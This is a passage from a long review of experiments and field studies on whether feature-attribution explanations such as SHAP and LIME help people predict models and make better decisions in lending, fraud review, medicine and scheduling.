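Two coefficients completely described the two-feature model in the apartment experiments, but a top-2 list for a model with 120 features omits 118 attributions. The experiments are therefore better evidence for building simpler models than for shortening the explanations of complicated ones.

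### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage and colleagues tested how much harder explanations made of rules become to use as they get longer. Participants were told about an imaginary computer system that had learned which food or medicine suited various aliens. Its explanation listed rules, such as which foods to offer when the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy. The researchers used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The explanations had 2, 5 or 10 lines. After the researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions, 128 participants remained in this part of the study.

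Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so ten lines took 8 or 9 seconds longer than two. The experiment used two settings, food and medicine, and the increase was statistically significant in only one of them. The paper's text names one setting and its table shows the other. Length had no clear effect on accuracy. This may be because participants were told to put accuracy before speed and could take as long as they needed. Lage and colleagues would expect longer explanations to cause more mistakes if participants had a time limit.

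The type of question made a bigger difference than the explanation's length. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer and made more mistakes when working out whether a changed input would affect the system's recommendation than when predicting the recommendation. Answering such what-if questions directly may do more to make explanations easier to use than removing a few lines.

In a separate experiment, each new concept (a combination of conditions that appeared several times in the rules) added about six seconds to people's response time. People were faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when the explanation named it and defined it separately, even though naming it made the rules shorter. Combining features under one heading may have the same drawback. A lender could replace 12 monthly card balances with a single row for card use, but readers would have to know what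 that row includes. The concepts in the experiment were new to everyone, so the delay is probably small for a loan officer who already thinks in terms of card use.

Rules are also easier to skip than attributions, because a reader can scan for the rule that applies and ignore the rest, while every row of an additive list contributes to the prediction. One second per line may therefore underestimate how long each row takes someone who is trying to use them all.

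### How people use signed bars

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied attributions themselves. They first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output, such as whether it would label a wine as type 1 or type 2. The models had five features. Some participants saw no explanation, and some saw importance bars, which showed how much each feature mattered to the prediction but not which label it supported. Others saw attributions, with a red or blue bar showing which label each feature supported.

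Without an explanation, people picked a few features that seemed to matter and ignored the others, even though there were only five. With importance bars, they used three main strategies:

- Some looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values.
- Others worked out from experience which label each feature pointed to, and then weighed the bars against each other.
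- A few looked for patterns in the bars alone, for example that a wine was type 1 whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol. This is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value.

Some people found the importance bars confusing and went back to guessing from a few features. With attributions, everyone used roughly the same method, adding up the red and blue bars and choosing the colour with the larger total. They often looked only at the longest bars and considered the shorter ones when the result was close. One person instead counted the bars of each colour.

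Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 online participants on three datasets. Each person practised with one type of explanation, or none, and then predicted the model's output for new cases. People in the explanation groups did this both with the explanation in view and without it. The table shows how often participants were right.

| | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
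| Never saw explanations | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Importance bars in view | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Attributions in view | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Practised with importance bars, tested without them | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Practised with attributions, tested without them | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |

The forest results show most clearly how little people may learn from adding up a list of attributions, in this case SHAP values. People were right almost 95% of the time while they could see the list, but once it was removed they did no better than people who had never seen one. They had been able to read the answer off the list, but apparently learned nothing about how the model used elevation or distance from a road.

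On the income data, people who had practised with attributions kept much of their advantage. That model used familiar features such as age and education, and the explanations came from LIME. The datasets, models and explanation methods all differed, so the contrast doesn't show that LIME teaches people more than SHAP does. The groups without explanations were also small, with roughly 16 people per dataset if the researchers kept to their planned proportions.

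### Simulated readers with one to nine features

All the people in these tests saw five features. To explore other numbers, Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote a computer model of the strategies they had observed. Each simulated reader considers only some of the features and remembers earlier cases imperfectly, recalling recent and similar ones more easily. The researchers adjusted the model's settings until the simulated readers' answers resembled those of the real participants. They then gave the simulated readers cases with SHAP explanations, varying the number of features from one to nine.

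Without explanations, the simulated readers became less accurate as the number of features increased. Importance bars reduced this decline. With attributions, the readers were more accurate with more features. If real people behave the same way, a lender who wants staff to predict its model's outputs from signed bars should not assume that showing fewer bars will help.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. The result follows partly from the simulation's design, because its readers can add up signed attributions directly and a fuller list gives them a more accurate total. The simulation doesn't include addition errors that become more common as the list grows, or readers who lose interest partway through. Its settings also came from people who had seen only five features, so the result for nine is already a guess, and the simulation provides no evidence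 about 120.

### Readers who stop after two bars

Shorter lists had more of an advantage in a different simulation. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of simulated reader. One used all the attributions to work out the prediction. The other had a limited "cognitive budget" and used only the two largest. Whether having few non-zero attributions helped depended on this budget. Nofshin and colleagues report that a study with real users confirmed that a limited budget affects how people engage with complex explanations.

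The applicant with 41 attributions had a risk of 50%, against a baseline of 10%. A reader who adds only the two largest attributions, +7 and +5, to the baseline will expect a risk of 22%. Her estimate will be the same whether the list has five rows or 41, so she gains nothing from the extra rows or from their removal.

The researchers created the short explanations in this simulation by searching for the few attributions that best reproduced the model's behaviour on their own, not by removing the bottom rows of the long ones. In one case, the full explanation had weights of −1.00, −0.96, 0.60 and 0.50, while the short one had −4.00 and 2.00 for the first and last features and zero for the others. LIME similarly chooses K features and then fits their weights. Evidence for explanations designed to be short therefore does not necessarily support cutting a SHAP list to its top five rows.

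The interviews by Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the number of features people use varies from case to case, since people looked at the smaller bars when the larger ones nearly cancelled out. In the computer model, the settings that best matched people who added up attributions used an average of 3.75 features. However, the researchers allowed a maximum of four, so this average may reflect the limit more than people's behaviour.

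The right length also depends on the task. Nofshin and colleagues contrast a rejected applicant, who may want only the main factors, with a compliance officer, who has to find out whether the model used gender or another forbidden feature. The officer needs every attribution, however small. If gender ranks 30th, a top-10 list will omit it and the model will appear not to use it.

### Adding up is easier than noticing

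Longer lists could help people predict the model's output while making it harder for them to notice when something is wrong. People can predict the output by adding up the signed bars, and more rows make the sum more complete. To notice a mistake, they have to check whether the values themselves make sense together, which adding up the bars doesn't require.

A shorter list makes the remaining rows easier to check, but it hides errors in the rows it leaves out. A loan officer with a five-row list might well notice an income of £41,000 that should be £14,000, if income is one of the five. If income has a small attribution, the list will omit it and she can't find the error there. With 120 rows, she could see that the bars raising the risk outweigh those lowering it and correctly predict a rejection without reading the row for income.

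The evidence for the two parts of this explanation is uneven. People clearly can predict a model's output by adding up signed bars, but the evidence that they do it better with more features comes only from simulated readers. The apartment experiments show that details of a model can distract people from an unusual case. They don't show that the distraction grows with the number of features, because it was already present with two features.

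An experiment could test both parts by giving loan officers the same applicants and predictions with SHAP lists of 5, 20 or 120 rows. Some applicants would have an error in their data, either near the top of the list or further down. The officers would predict the model's decision with and without the list, and say whether anything in the application looked wrong. The shorter lists would need a row totalling the omitted contributions, so that every list added up to the prediction.

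## Experiments on whether attributions improve decisions

A loan officer who can predict the model's output still needs to know when to overrule it. Researchers have run trials with online workers, fraud analysts and doctors to test whether attributions improve such decisions. In most of the trials, adding SHAP or LIME explanations had no clear benefit over showing the prediction alone, even when the explanations made people more confident.

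### What to compare

Suppose the lender tests its system on 100 past applications whose outcomes it knows, with these (invented) results:

| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Loan officers alone | 60 |
| Loan officers with the model's prediction | 70 |
| Loan officers with the prediction and a SHAP chart | 71 |
| The model alone | 75 |

Officers who see both the prediction and the chart get 11 more decisions right than officers without help. The prediction accounts for 10 of these, but a lender that tested only those two conditions might credit the chart with all 11. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's value to people's decisions as the average difference it makes to their accuracy, which is 1 point here. The last row shows that the lender would get more decisions right by leaving the officers out.

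The 2018 trial by Lundberg and colleagues with five anaesthetists had no condition like the one in the second row, so it can't show how much SHAP contributed.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared the decisions people made with no AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction and an explanation. The predictions tended to improve decisions, with or without an explanation.

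SHAP calculates its list from the model and the applicant's features, so the list contains no new facts about the applicant. It therefore isn't obvious that such an explanation should add anything to a prediction. It can still help an officer with limited time, for instance by pointing to a figure she overlooked or by showing that the prediction depends on a value she has reason to doubt.

Some experiments suggest that explanations can improve people's decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* re-analyses one study in which people judged whether texts were deceptive and another in which they judged whether texts were positive or negative. In the deception task, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy. The paper also estimates that explanations could improve accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% in the two tasks, compared with showing the prediction alone, if they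 helped people make full use of the information in the texts.

### Choosing the better of two models

In the Airbnb experiment by Dinu and colleagues, which used random charts as a placebo, participants chose which of two models to use, a decision developers often face. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and both were used to price listings in New York. The Los Angeles model was less accurate there, although it had scored better on Los Angeles listings.

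SHAP charts led to better choices than random ones, mainly on the version of the data with more features. But a real explanation can apparently lead to worse choices than a meaningless one. Some participants saw the actual weights of simple models instead of SHAP charts. With ridge regression, a common kind of weighted sum, they were right 50.9% of the time overall and 46.7% on the version with more features, compared with 60.2% for people with random charts.

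The comparison between SHAP and ridge is not entirely fair, because the charts described different models. In the version with more features, the two models behind the SHAP charts scored 0.65 and 0.29 for accuracy on the New York test listings, while the two ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. The wider gap between the SHAP group's models may have made the worse one easier to spot.

Dinu and colleagues also varied the length of the charts from 1 to 19 features and found no evidence that length affected people's choices. The estimated effect on the log-odds scale was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If that is the effect of each additional feature, going from 1 feature to 19 would raise a 50% chance of choosing correctly to about 75% at the upper end of the interval and reduce it to about 37% at the lower end. That range is too wide to show how long a chart should be.

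### Approving loans and checking alerts

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. Most had little experience with such decisions. Each application listed 11 facts, such as income. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction, and its accuracy on unseen data, which was 83%. The other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation:

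- a bar chart of SHAP attributions
- three similar applications from the training data
- a rule that almost always leads to the same prediction
- three counterfactual explanations, which are versions of the application with changes that would have reversed the prediction

Participants practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each, and then decided eight more without feedback. The AI was right about five of those last eight, so someone who followed it every time would score 62.5%.

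Cau and Spano expected people with SHAP charts to make the most accurate decisions. The p-value for SHAP was 0.035, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but they had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. The p-value for counterfactual explanations, 0.015, was also above that threshold. They then compared the groups in pairs and found no significant differences. The main test therefore gives no good evidence that any of the explanations improved on the prediction alone.

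In the abstract, Cau and Spano nevertheless credit counterfactual explanations with better overall accuracy. The best support for this is a later, exploratory analysis that accounted for whether the AI was right. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, which more than doubles the odds, but this effect was 0.84 smaller when the AI was right. If 0.87 is the effect when the AI was wrong, as it usually would be in this kind of model, counterfactuals helped people overrule wrong predictions and made almost no difference when the AI was right. Cau and Spano suggest instead that counterfactuals may sometimes confuse people when the AI is right.

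Loan officers need explanations that help them overrule wrong predictions, so a new experiment should be designed to test this result. It shouldn't rely on participants' opinions, because people rated counterfactual explanations as harder to understand than SHAP charts, and a lender that chose between them by survey would pick SHAP.

The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people would agree with a prediction. Yet only two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones.

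*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested SHAP on alerts, which are cases that a model has flagged for a person to check. 159 people with basic knowledge of explainable machine learning judged whether alerts were correct, with and without SHAP explanations. They did not perform significantly better with the explanations. SHAP influenced how they reasoned, but here too the model's confidence score was their main source of evidence. Similarly, seeing a model's coefficients did not improve people's estimates in the apartment-price experiments.

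### Two trials with the same fraud analysts

Lay participants may do poorly because they don't know the subject. Two trials at a large online retailer avoided this problem by testing the three fraud analysts who review its suspicious transactions. A model scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000 for its risk of fraud. The retailer's system approves most transactions below 500 and declines those above 617, and the analysts decide the ones in between.

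Jesus and colleagues described the first trial in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021). The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or both with an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. The researchers reported that explanations significantly increased accuracy. Unlike the anaesthesia trial, this one included a condition in which people saw the model's prediction without an explanation. However, half of the transactions were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally see, and every correct decision counted equally, whether the purchase was worth $10 or $1,000.

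Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the trial with the same three analysts and new transactions, and made it more realistic:

- Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, the actual rate.
- The analysts could pass a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, as they do in their normal work.
- The main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost.
- Each condition had 500 transactions. The first trial had 200 or 300.
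- Two placebo conditions showed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

As before, the explanations listed the six features with the largest attributions, in green if they pointed towards a legitimate purchase and in red if they pointed towards fraud. There were 112 features in total, according to Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), who analysed the trial in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies*.

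The measure of success matters because some mistakes cost much more than others. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the transaction's value, to allow for further losses such as penalties from card processors. They counted a wrongly blocked sale as a loss of 0.8 times its value, because some customers pay another way and most come back. They counted an approved legitimate sale as a gain of four times its value, which included the customer's future purchases.

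Suppose 100 transactions are worth $100 each and 15 are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time but loses 15 × $300 = $4,500, or about 13% of the total. Her accuracy would be higher than the real analysts achieved in any condition, and her losses would be higher too:

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Mean time per decision | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught | Sent to a senior colleague |
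|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

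The score made the analysts more accurate and almost 28 seconds faster, but did not clearly reduce lost revenue. Adding TreeSHAP slowed them by about 16 seconds, and adding TreeInterpreter slowed them by about 14. None of the three explanation methods significantly changed lost revenue, accuracy or the number of transactions that analysts passed on, and results with the placebos were similar. Because the retailer also judges its analysts on speed, Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations made things worse.

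Reading time explains only part of the slowdown. The averages include a 600-second penalty for each transaction sent to a senior colleague, and the analysts sent about 16 with TreeSHAP compared with 11 with the score alone. The extra transactions account for 6 of the 16 seconds of the slowdown. Without the penalty, the analysts spent about 38 seconds per decision with the score alone, 48 with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features. Having any chart to look at seems to have added about ten seconds, whether or not the chart was meaningful.

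The trial doesn't rule out a modest effect on revenue in either direction. Martin and colleagues' 90% intervals for lost revenue were 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. The analysts also caught a smaller share of the fraud when they had explanations. With TreeSHAP, the share fell from 49% to 38%, which means about eight more missed frauds out of the roughly 75 in each condition. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would matter to a retailer if it were real.

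### Whether the explanations had anything to offer

Martin and colleagues tested whether the lists in the fraud trial contained anything that could have improved the decisions. They replaced the analysts with computer models, as Chen and colleagues had done for the furniture task. They trained each model on 1,000 transactions to detect fraud, using the same information the analysts had seen, and tested it on 500 more.

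These simulated analysts lost 9.7% of possible revenue without explanations, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter and 10.3% with LIME. The intervals overlapped widely, and no explanation method was significantly better than no explanation. This suggests that the lists offered little help with detecting fraud, even to a reader who considers every number. The result isn't conclusive, because the samples were small and a different kind of computer model might have found more. People may also benefit in ways a simulation doesn't capture, for example by connecting a highlighted address with something they remember from another case.

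Martin and colleagues also tried removing the transaction data, so that the simulated analysts had only the score and the six listed features. The loss barely changed with TreeInterpreter, but it rose from 8.1% to 9.7% with TreeSHAP and from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME, where the difference was significant. The researchers suggest that a short list might therefore replace the transaction data and save analysts time.

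They then asked the three real analysts to rate, from 0 to 4, how important each feature was for various reasons to suspect or clear a transaction. The features in TreeSHAP's lists had an average rating of 2.15 for fraudulent transactions but only 1.22 for legitimate ones. The analysts explained that when a transaction is legitimate, all of its features can matter about equally. Six features may be enough to show what looks suspicious, but analysts may also need to check that no other feature looks suspicious before they clear a customer.

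### Confidence without better decisions

The fraud analysts rated their confidence after each decision. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Explanations from LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter raised the 24% by more than 10 percentage points. The explanations also made the analysts feel better informed, but did not improve their decisions. If the retailer had relied on its staff's opinions of the explanations, it would probably have kept them.

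When the charts showed random or irrelevant features, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the quality of their information even lower than when they had only the data. A chart alone did not reassure them, and they clearly noticed that these placebos were poor explanations. They still lost about as much revenue with the placebos as with the real explanations.

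The trial had only three participants, so it is weak evidence of how other analysts would respond. The three were the only analysts who do this job for the retailer, and statistical models that allowed for differences between them gave the same results for decision time. The order of the conditions is a more serious limitation, because everyone started with the data alone, then got the score, and saw the explanations last. Practice could therefore account for some of the time the score appeared to save.

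Practice should also have helped the analysts when they saw explanations, yet they slowed down. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, so some of the delay may reflect getting used to a new display. The placebos came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore the charts, which makes the comparison between real and placebo explanations less reliable. Order is a less convincing reason for the changes in confidence, which rose with the real explanations and then fell with the placebos.

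HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which plain-language explanations from large language models made people more confident even when the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice, and did best when they saw only the prediction. These explanations were not attribution lists, but the result suggests that making an explanation more readable may not improve decisions.

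### Accepting advice and being right

Some medical studies measure whether doctors accept an AI's advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations made decisions about short case descriptions, first on their own and again after seeing the system's advice. The advice was either the result alone, the result with SHAP, or the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each version came with six cases.

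Doctors accepted the advice most readily when it came with the clinical interpretation. Their average ratings for whether they would like to use the system frequently were 2.97 with the result only, 3.63 with SHAP added, and 4.08 with both SHAP and the clinical interpretation. Doctors who reported more trust and satisfaction tended to accept more of the advice.

This is useful evidence about what makes doctors willing to use a system, but greater acceptance can improve or harm decisions. Suppose a lender's model gives the right advice on 80 of 100 applications, and officers accept 70% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. They accept 56 correct recommendations and reject 6 wrong ones, so they make 62 good decisions. If a persuasive chart raises acceptance to 90% for both right and wrong advice, they accept 72 correct recommendations and reject 2 wrong ones, for 74 good decisions. But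 on 100 unusual applications where the model is right only 40 times, the same increase in acceptance would reduce good decisions from 46 to 42.

The chart did not help officers recognise bad advice in either case. To show that it does, a study would have to report acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, and find that people accepted more of the right advice or less of the wrong advice. People may like an explanation for reasons that have little to do with whether it helps them tell the two apart. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, for example, many heart-care professionals said that SHAP's explanations matched their clinical experience, but the explanations might also match it when the prediction is wrong.

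### What the meta-analyses find

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because experiments measure performance in different ways, researchers often convert each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. A g of 0.5 means the average person in one group does better than about 69% of the people in the other.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the largest and most recent of these analyses, covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). In the invented lending example, people made 71 correct decisions with the AI and 60 without it, while the AI alone made 75. The estimate of −0.35 comes from only 171 effect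 sizes, because few experiments measured how well the AI did without people.

In an analysis that Vaccaro and colleagues describe as exploratory, AI that gave explanations was associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. The analysis doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, and the experiments also differed in many other ways. It included only generative AI and excluded simple predictive models, so it doesn't test SHAP or LIME.

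Their 2024 meta-analysis is more relevant here because it mostly covered older kinds of AI. It found a similar pattern, with people and AI together doing better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Even with explanations, the combination did not outperform the better one.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis had a chance to learn. In a typical study, people made 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions were right. Only 10 of the studies included conditions with such feedback.

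When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse working with the AI than the better of the person or the AI did alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it was based on only 24 effect sizes and the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This makes sense for attribution lists, since a loan officer who sees which loans default might discover, for instance, that the model tends to be wrong when a recent job change tops the list. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. Feedback in lending is also slow and incomplete, because a loan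 may take years to default and the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

The fraud analysts got no feedback during their trial either, and they told Amarasinghe and colleagues that this was an important difference from their normal work. So the trial may underestimate what they could eventually learn from explanations.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis, provides the most direct evidence on the value of adding an explanation to a prediction. In studies with 4,589 participants, people given both a prediction and an explanation performed better on average than people without any help. In studies with 7,706 participants, they performed only slightly better on average than people given the prediction alone.

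## What practitioners do with attribution lists and what they find missing

The trials show that attributions add little to decisions on average, but not how people use them. To find out, researchers have watched data scientists at work, interviewed doctors and recorded how often nurses open an explanation. In these studies, most people like attribution lists and say they help, but many misread them. Participants also often ask for information the lists don't contain.

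Interviews can reveal what users want, what confuses them and whether an explanation fits into their working day. Usage logs record what people open, which may differ from what they say they open. Neither can show that explanations lead to better decisions. A loan officer who opened 300 charts last month may have studied each one or closed it after a second. She may also be wrong when she says the charts help her, like the fraud analysts who felt better informed by explanations that did not improve their decisions.

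### Data scientists who explained errors away

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find the kinds of problems they meet at work. They planted several errors in the census data on income, including the false age of 38 for some high earners that Chen and colleagues later used. After a tutorial, eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model, five with SHAP and six with a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read it directly.

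| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Many high earners have the age 38 | 4 |
| Two features record the same education | 3 |
| Working hours are grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Participants still noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

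Some saw the odd pattern and explained it away. One SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, saw that the result matched SHAP's and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same corrupted data as SHAP, so the results would match whether or not the ages were right. Another SHAP user admitted not fully understanding what the values were, but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. A third noticed that the charts used different scales, began to doubt earlier answers and stopped trusting the tool.

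Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These scrambled charts worked much like a placebo explanation. People who saw them had less confidence in the model, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were not detectably less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use as people who saw correct charts did. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it favourably for deployment.

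One person who was shown scrambled SHAP charts wrote that being married, white, college-educated and in full-time work indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". That is a reasonable description of American incomes in 1994, but the scrambled chart did not show what the model had learned.

### Settling for a plausible answer

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, suspected that people who use such tools satisfice, meaning they stop at the first answer that seems good enough. To test this, they asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the same kind of altered income data. Some had SHAP or GAM charts, others had interactive tools with many more options, and a control group had to find or write code for any explanation they wanted.

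| | Control group | SHAP charts | Interactive tool with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the questions | 19.7 min | 4.6 min | 4.6 min |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 42.4% | 41.7% |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so guessing would score 40%. People with SHAP scored barely above that. Some wrong options looked right on the chart, and others merely fitted common sense. For instance, one question asked what the model had predicted for a certain person, and a tempting wrong answer was a low income because the person had never married.

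This is stronger evidence than an interview, but it doesn't show that people understand a model better without any explanation. The control group had hints and links to explanation software, and for one question the hint included the same chart that the other groups saw. They may have learned more because they had to read documentation and produce their own results. Their completion times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes. For one question, participants had to identify which change to a person's details would reverse the prediction, and SHAP attributions can't reliably show that.

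People who had spent more hours with explanation tools were somewhat less likely to choose an answer just because it looked right on the chart, but they still settled for plausible answers. People who were less confident in their answers tended to get more of them right. The correlation was weak (−0.25), but it suggests that a team's most confident member may not be the best person to check a model.

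### Several rankings of the same features

A single ranking makes it easy to settle for a simple answer. Okeson and colleagues invited the ten developers they had interviewed to a second study, and seven took part. The developers first saw SHAP's usual global ranking, which orders features by average absolute attribution. They then saw the same features ranked in three other ways: by the full range of their attributions, by that range without the most extreme 5% at each end, and by how often each feature was among the top three for an individual case.

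Ranking features by average attribution gave a different order from ranking them by how often they were among a person's top three. In the income data, capital gain had the third-highest average attribution (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average (0.43) but reached the top three for 34%.

With only the usual ranking, most developers described the model by its top three to five features. The extra rankings made them less sure, and one no longer knew which ranking to trust. Five used disagreements between the rankings to look for unusual behaviour or errors, and one of them traced capital gain's high average to a few extreme cases. Another developer, working with medical data, found a group of patients with an implausibly low diastolic blood pressure of under 20.

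The developers' doubts were justified, because the first ranking had hidden real complications. A beeswarm plot in both stages showed how each feature's attributions varied, but it had not made the developers equally cautious. Adding information may therefore change little unless the display draws attention to it. However, all seven saw the single ranking first, so some of their later doubts may have come from spending longer with the model.

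They also worried about time, and one said that people in industry are often too rushed to explore several rankings. In the earlier interviews, developers had asked for quicker ways to analyse features, a way to see the combined influence of related features, and some indication of how reliable an explanation is.

### What clinicians liked and what confused them

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Participants saw a prototype that uses seven laboratory values to estimate the risk of decompensation, when a patient's heart failure suddenly gets worse. Everyone saw the same patient's prediction with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactual examples and a rule based on two of the values.

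Twelve of the 15 experts ranked SHAP first because its bars and colours gave them a quick overview. Ten criticised the two-value rule as too simple, and one said that experienced cardiologists prefer to see a broader set of data. The experts apparently found two values too few and could cope with seven bars, but the explanations also differed in format, and nobody saw a list of 30 or 100 features.

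People could like the chart without knowing what its numbers meant. Seven of the 15 participants showed some confusion about the values, and a cardiologist with 25 years' experience said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." The researchers reported that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion, but they did not test this by asking anyone to predict the model's output or make a real decision.

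*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022) reports more uncertainty, although its attribution list had only three rows. The prototype estimates the risk that a person with ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, has a poor quality of life. It uses the person's age at onset, the main caregiver's employment status before becoming the caregiver, and a score for breathlessness when lying flat. A SHAP force plot explained each prediction.

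The researchers invited all 28 members of a specialist team in Dublin to take a survey, and eight replied. Seven of the eight said they wouldn't use a system that gave no explanations. They were less enthusiastic about this particular explanation:

| Does the chart or explanation help you ... | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| understand the predictions? | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| justify your decisions to others? | 3 | 4 | 1 |
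| trust the predictions? | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| decide what to do? | 2 | 5 | 1 |

One person suggested a short text about how each feature affected the prediction. The researchers added written descriptions and replaced the force plot with a bar chart, but did not report a test of the new version. Eight replies are too few to show how common these doubts are among clinicians. But the list had only three features, so its length is very unlikely to have caused them.

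### How often nurses looked at SHAP

Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, studied SHAP explanations in daily use at a hospital in Taiwan, which switched from manual to AI-assisted scheduling for 156 nurses in July 2023. Each nurse had an hour of training and could open explanations of her own assignments. Over the next six months, 82 of them (53%) viewed the explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. The researchers did not test whether the nurses understood what they saw.

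In a survey, 122 nurses said that SHAP explanations helped them understand their shifts, 40 more than the number who regularly looked at the explanations. Some of those who didn't look regularly may have looked occasionally or had a manager explain a chart to them, but others may have been showing approval of the new system.

Nurses who viewed explanations more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), but Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may be more inclined to look. The schedules had also become fairer. Novices made up 27% of the nurses, and their share of night shifts fell from 42% to 27%, so they had reason to be happier even if they never viewed an explanation.

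All eight managers and 21 of the 24 nurses interviewed also described the explanations as a way to resolve conflicts. One manager, who could show SHAP's explanation to anyone who questioned a shift, reported fewer complaints about unfair schedules as a result. This may well benefit the hospital, but an explanation can end a dispute without correctly explaining the shift. SHAP explained a model that estimated how much work each nurse could take on. A separate program then assigned the shifts, taking into account staffing needs, rest rules and everyone's preferences. A list of attributions for one nurse's capacity therefore can't fully explain why she is working on Saturday night and her colleague isn't.

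### Features made for the model

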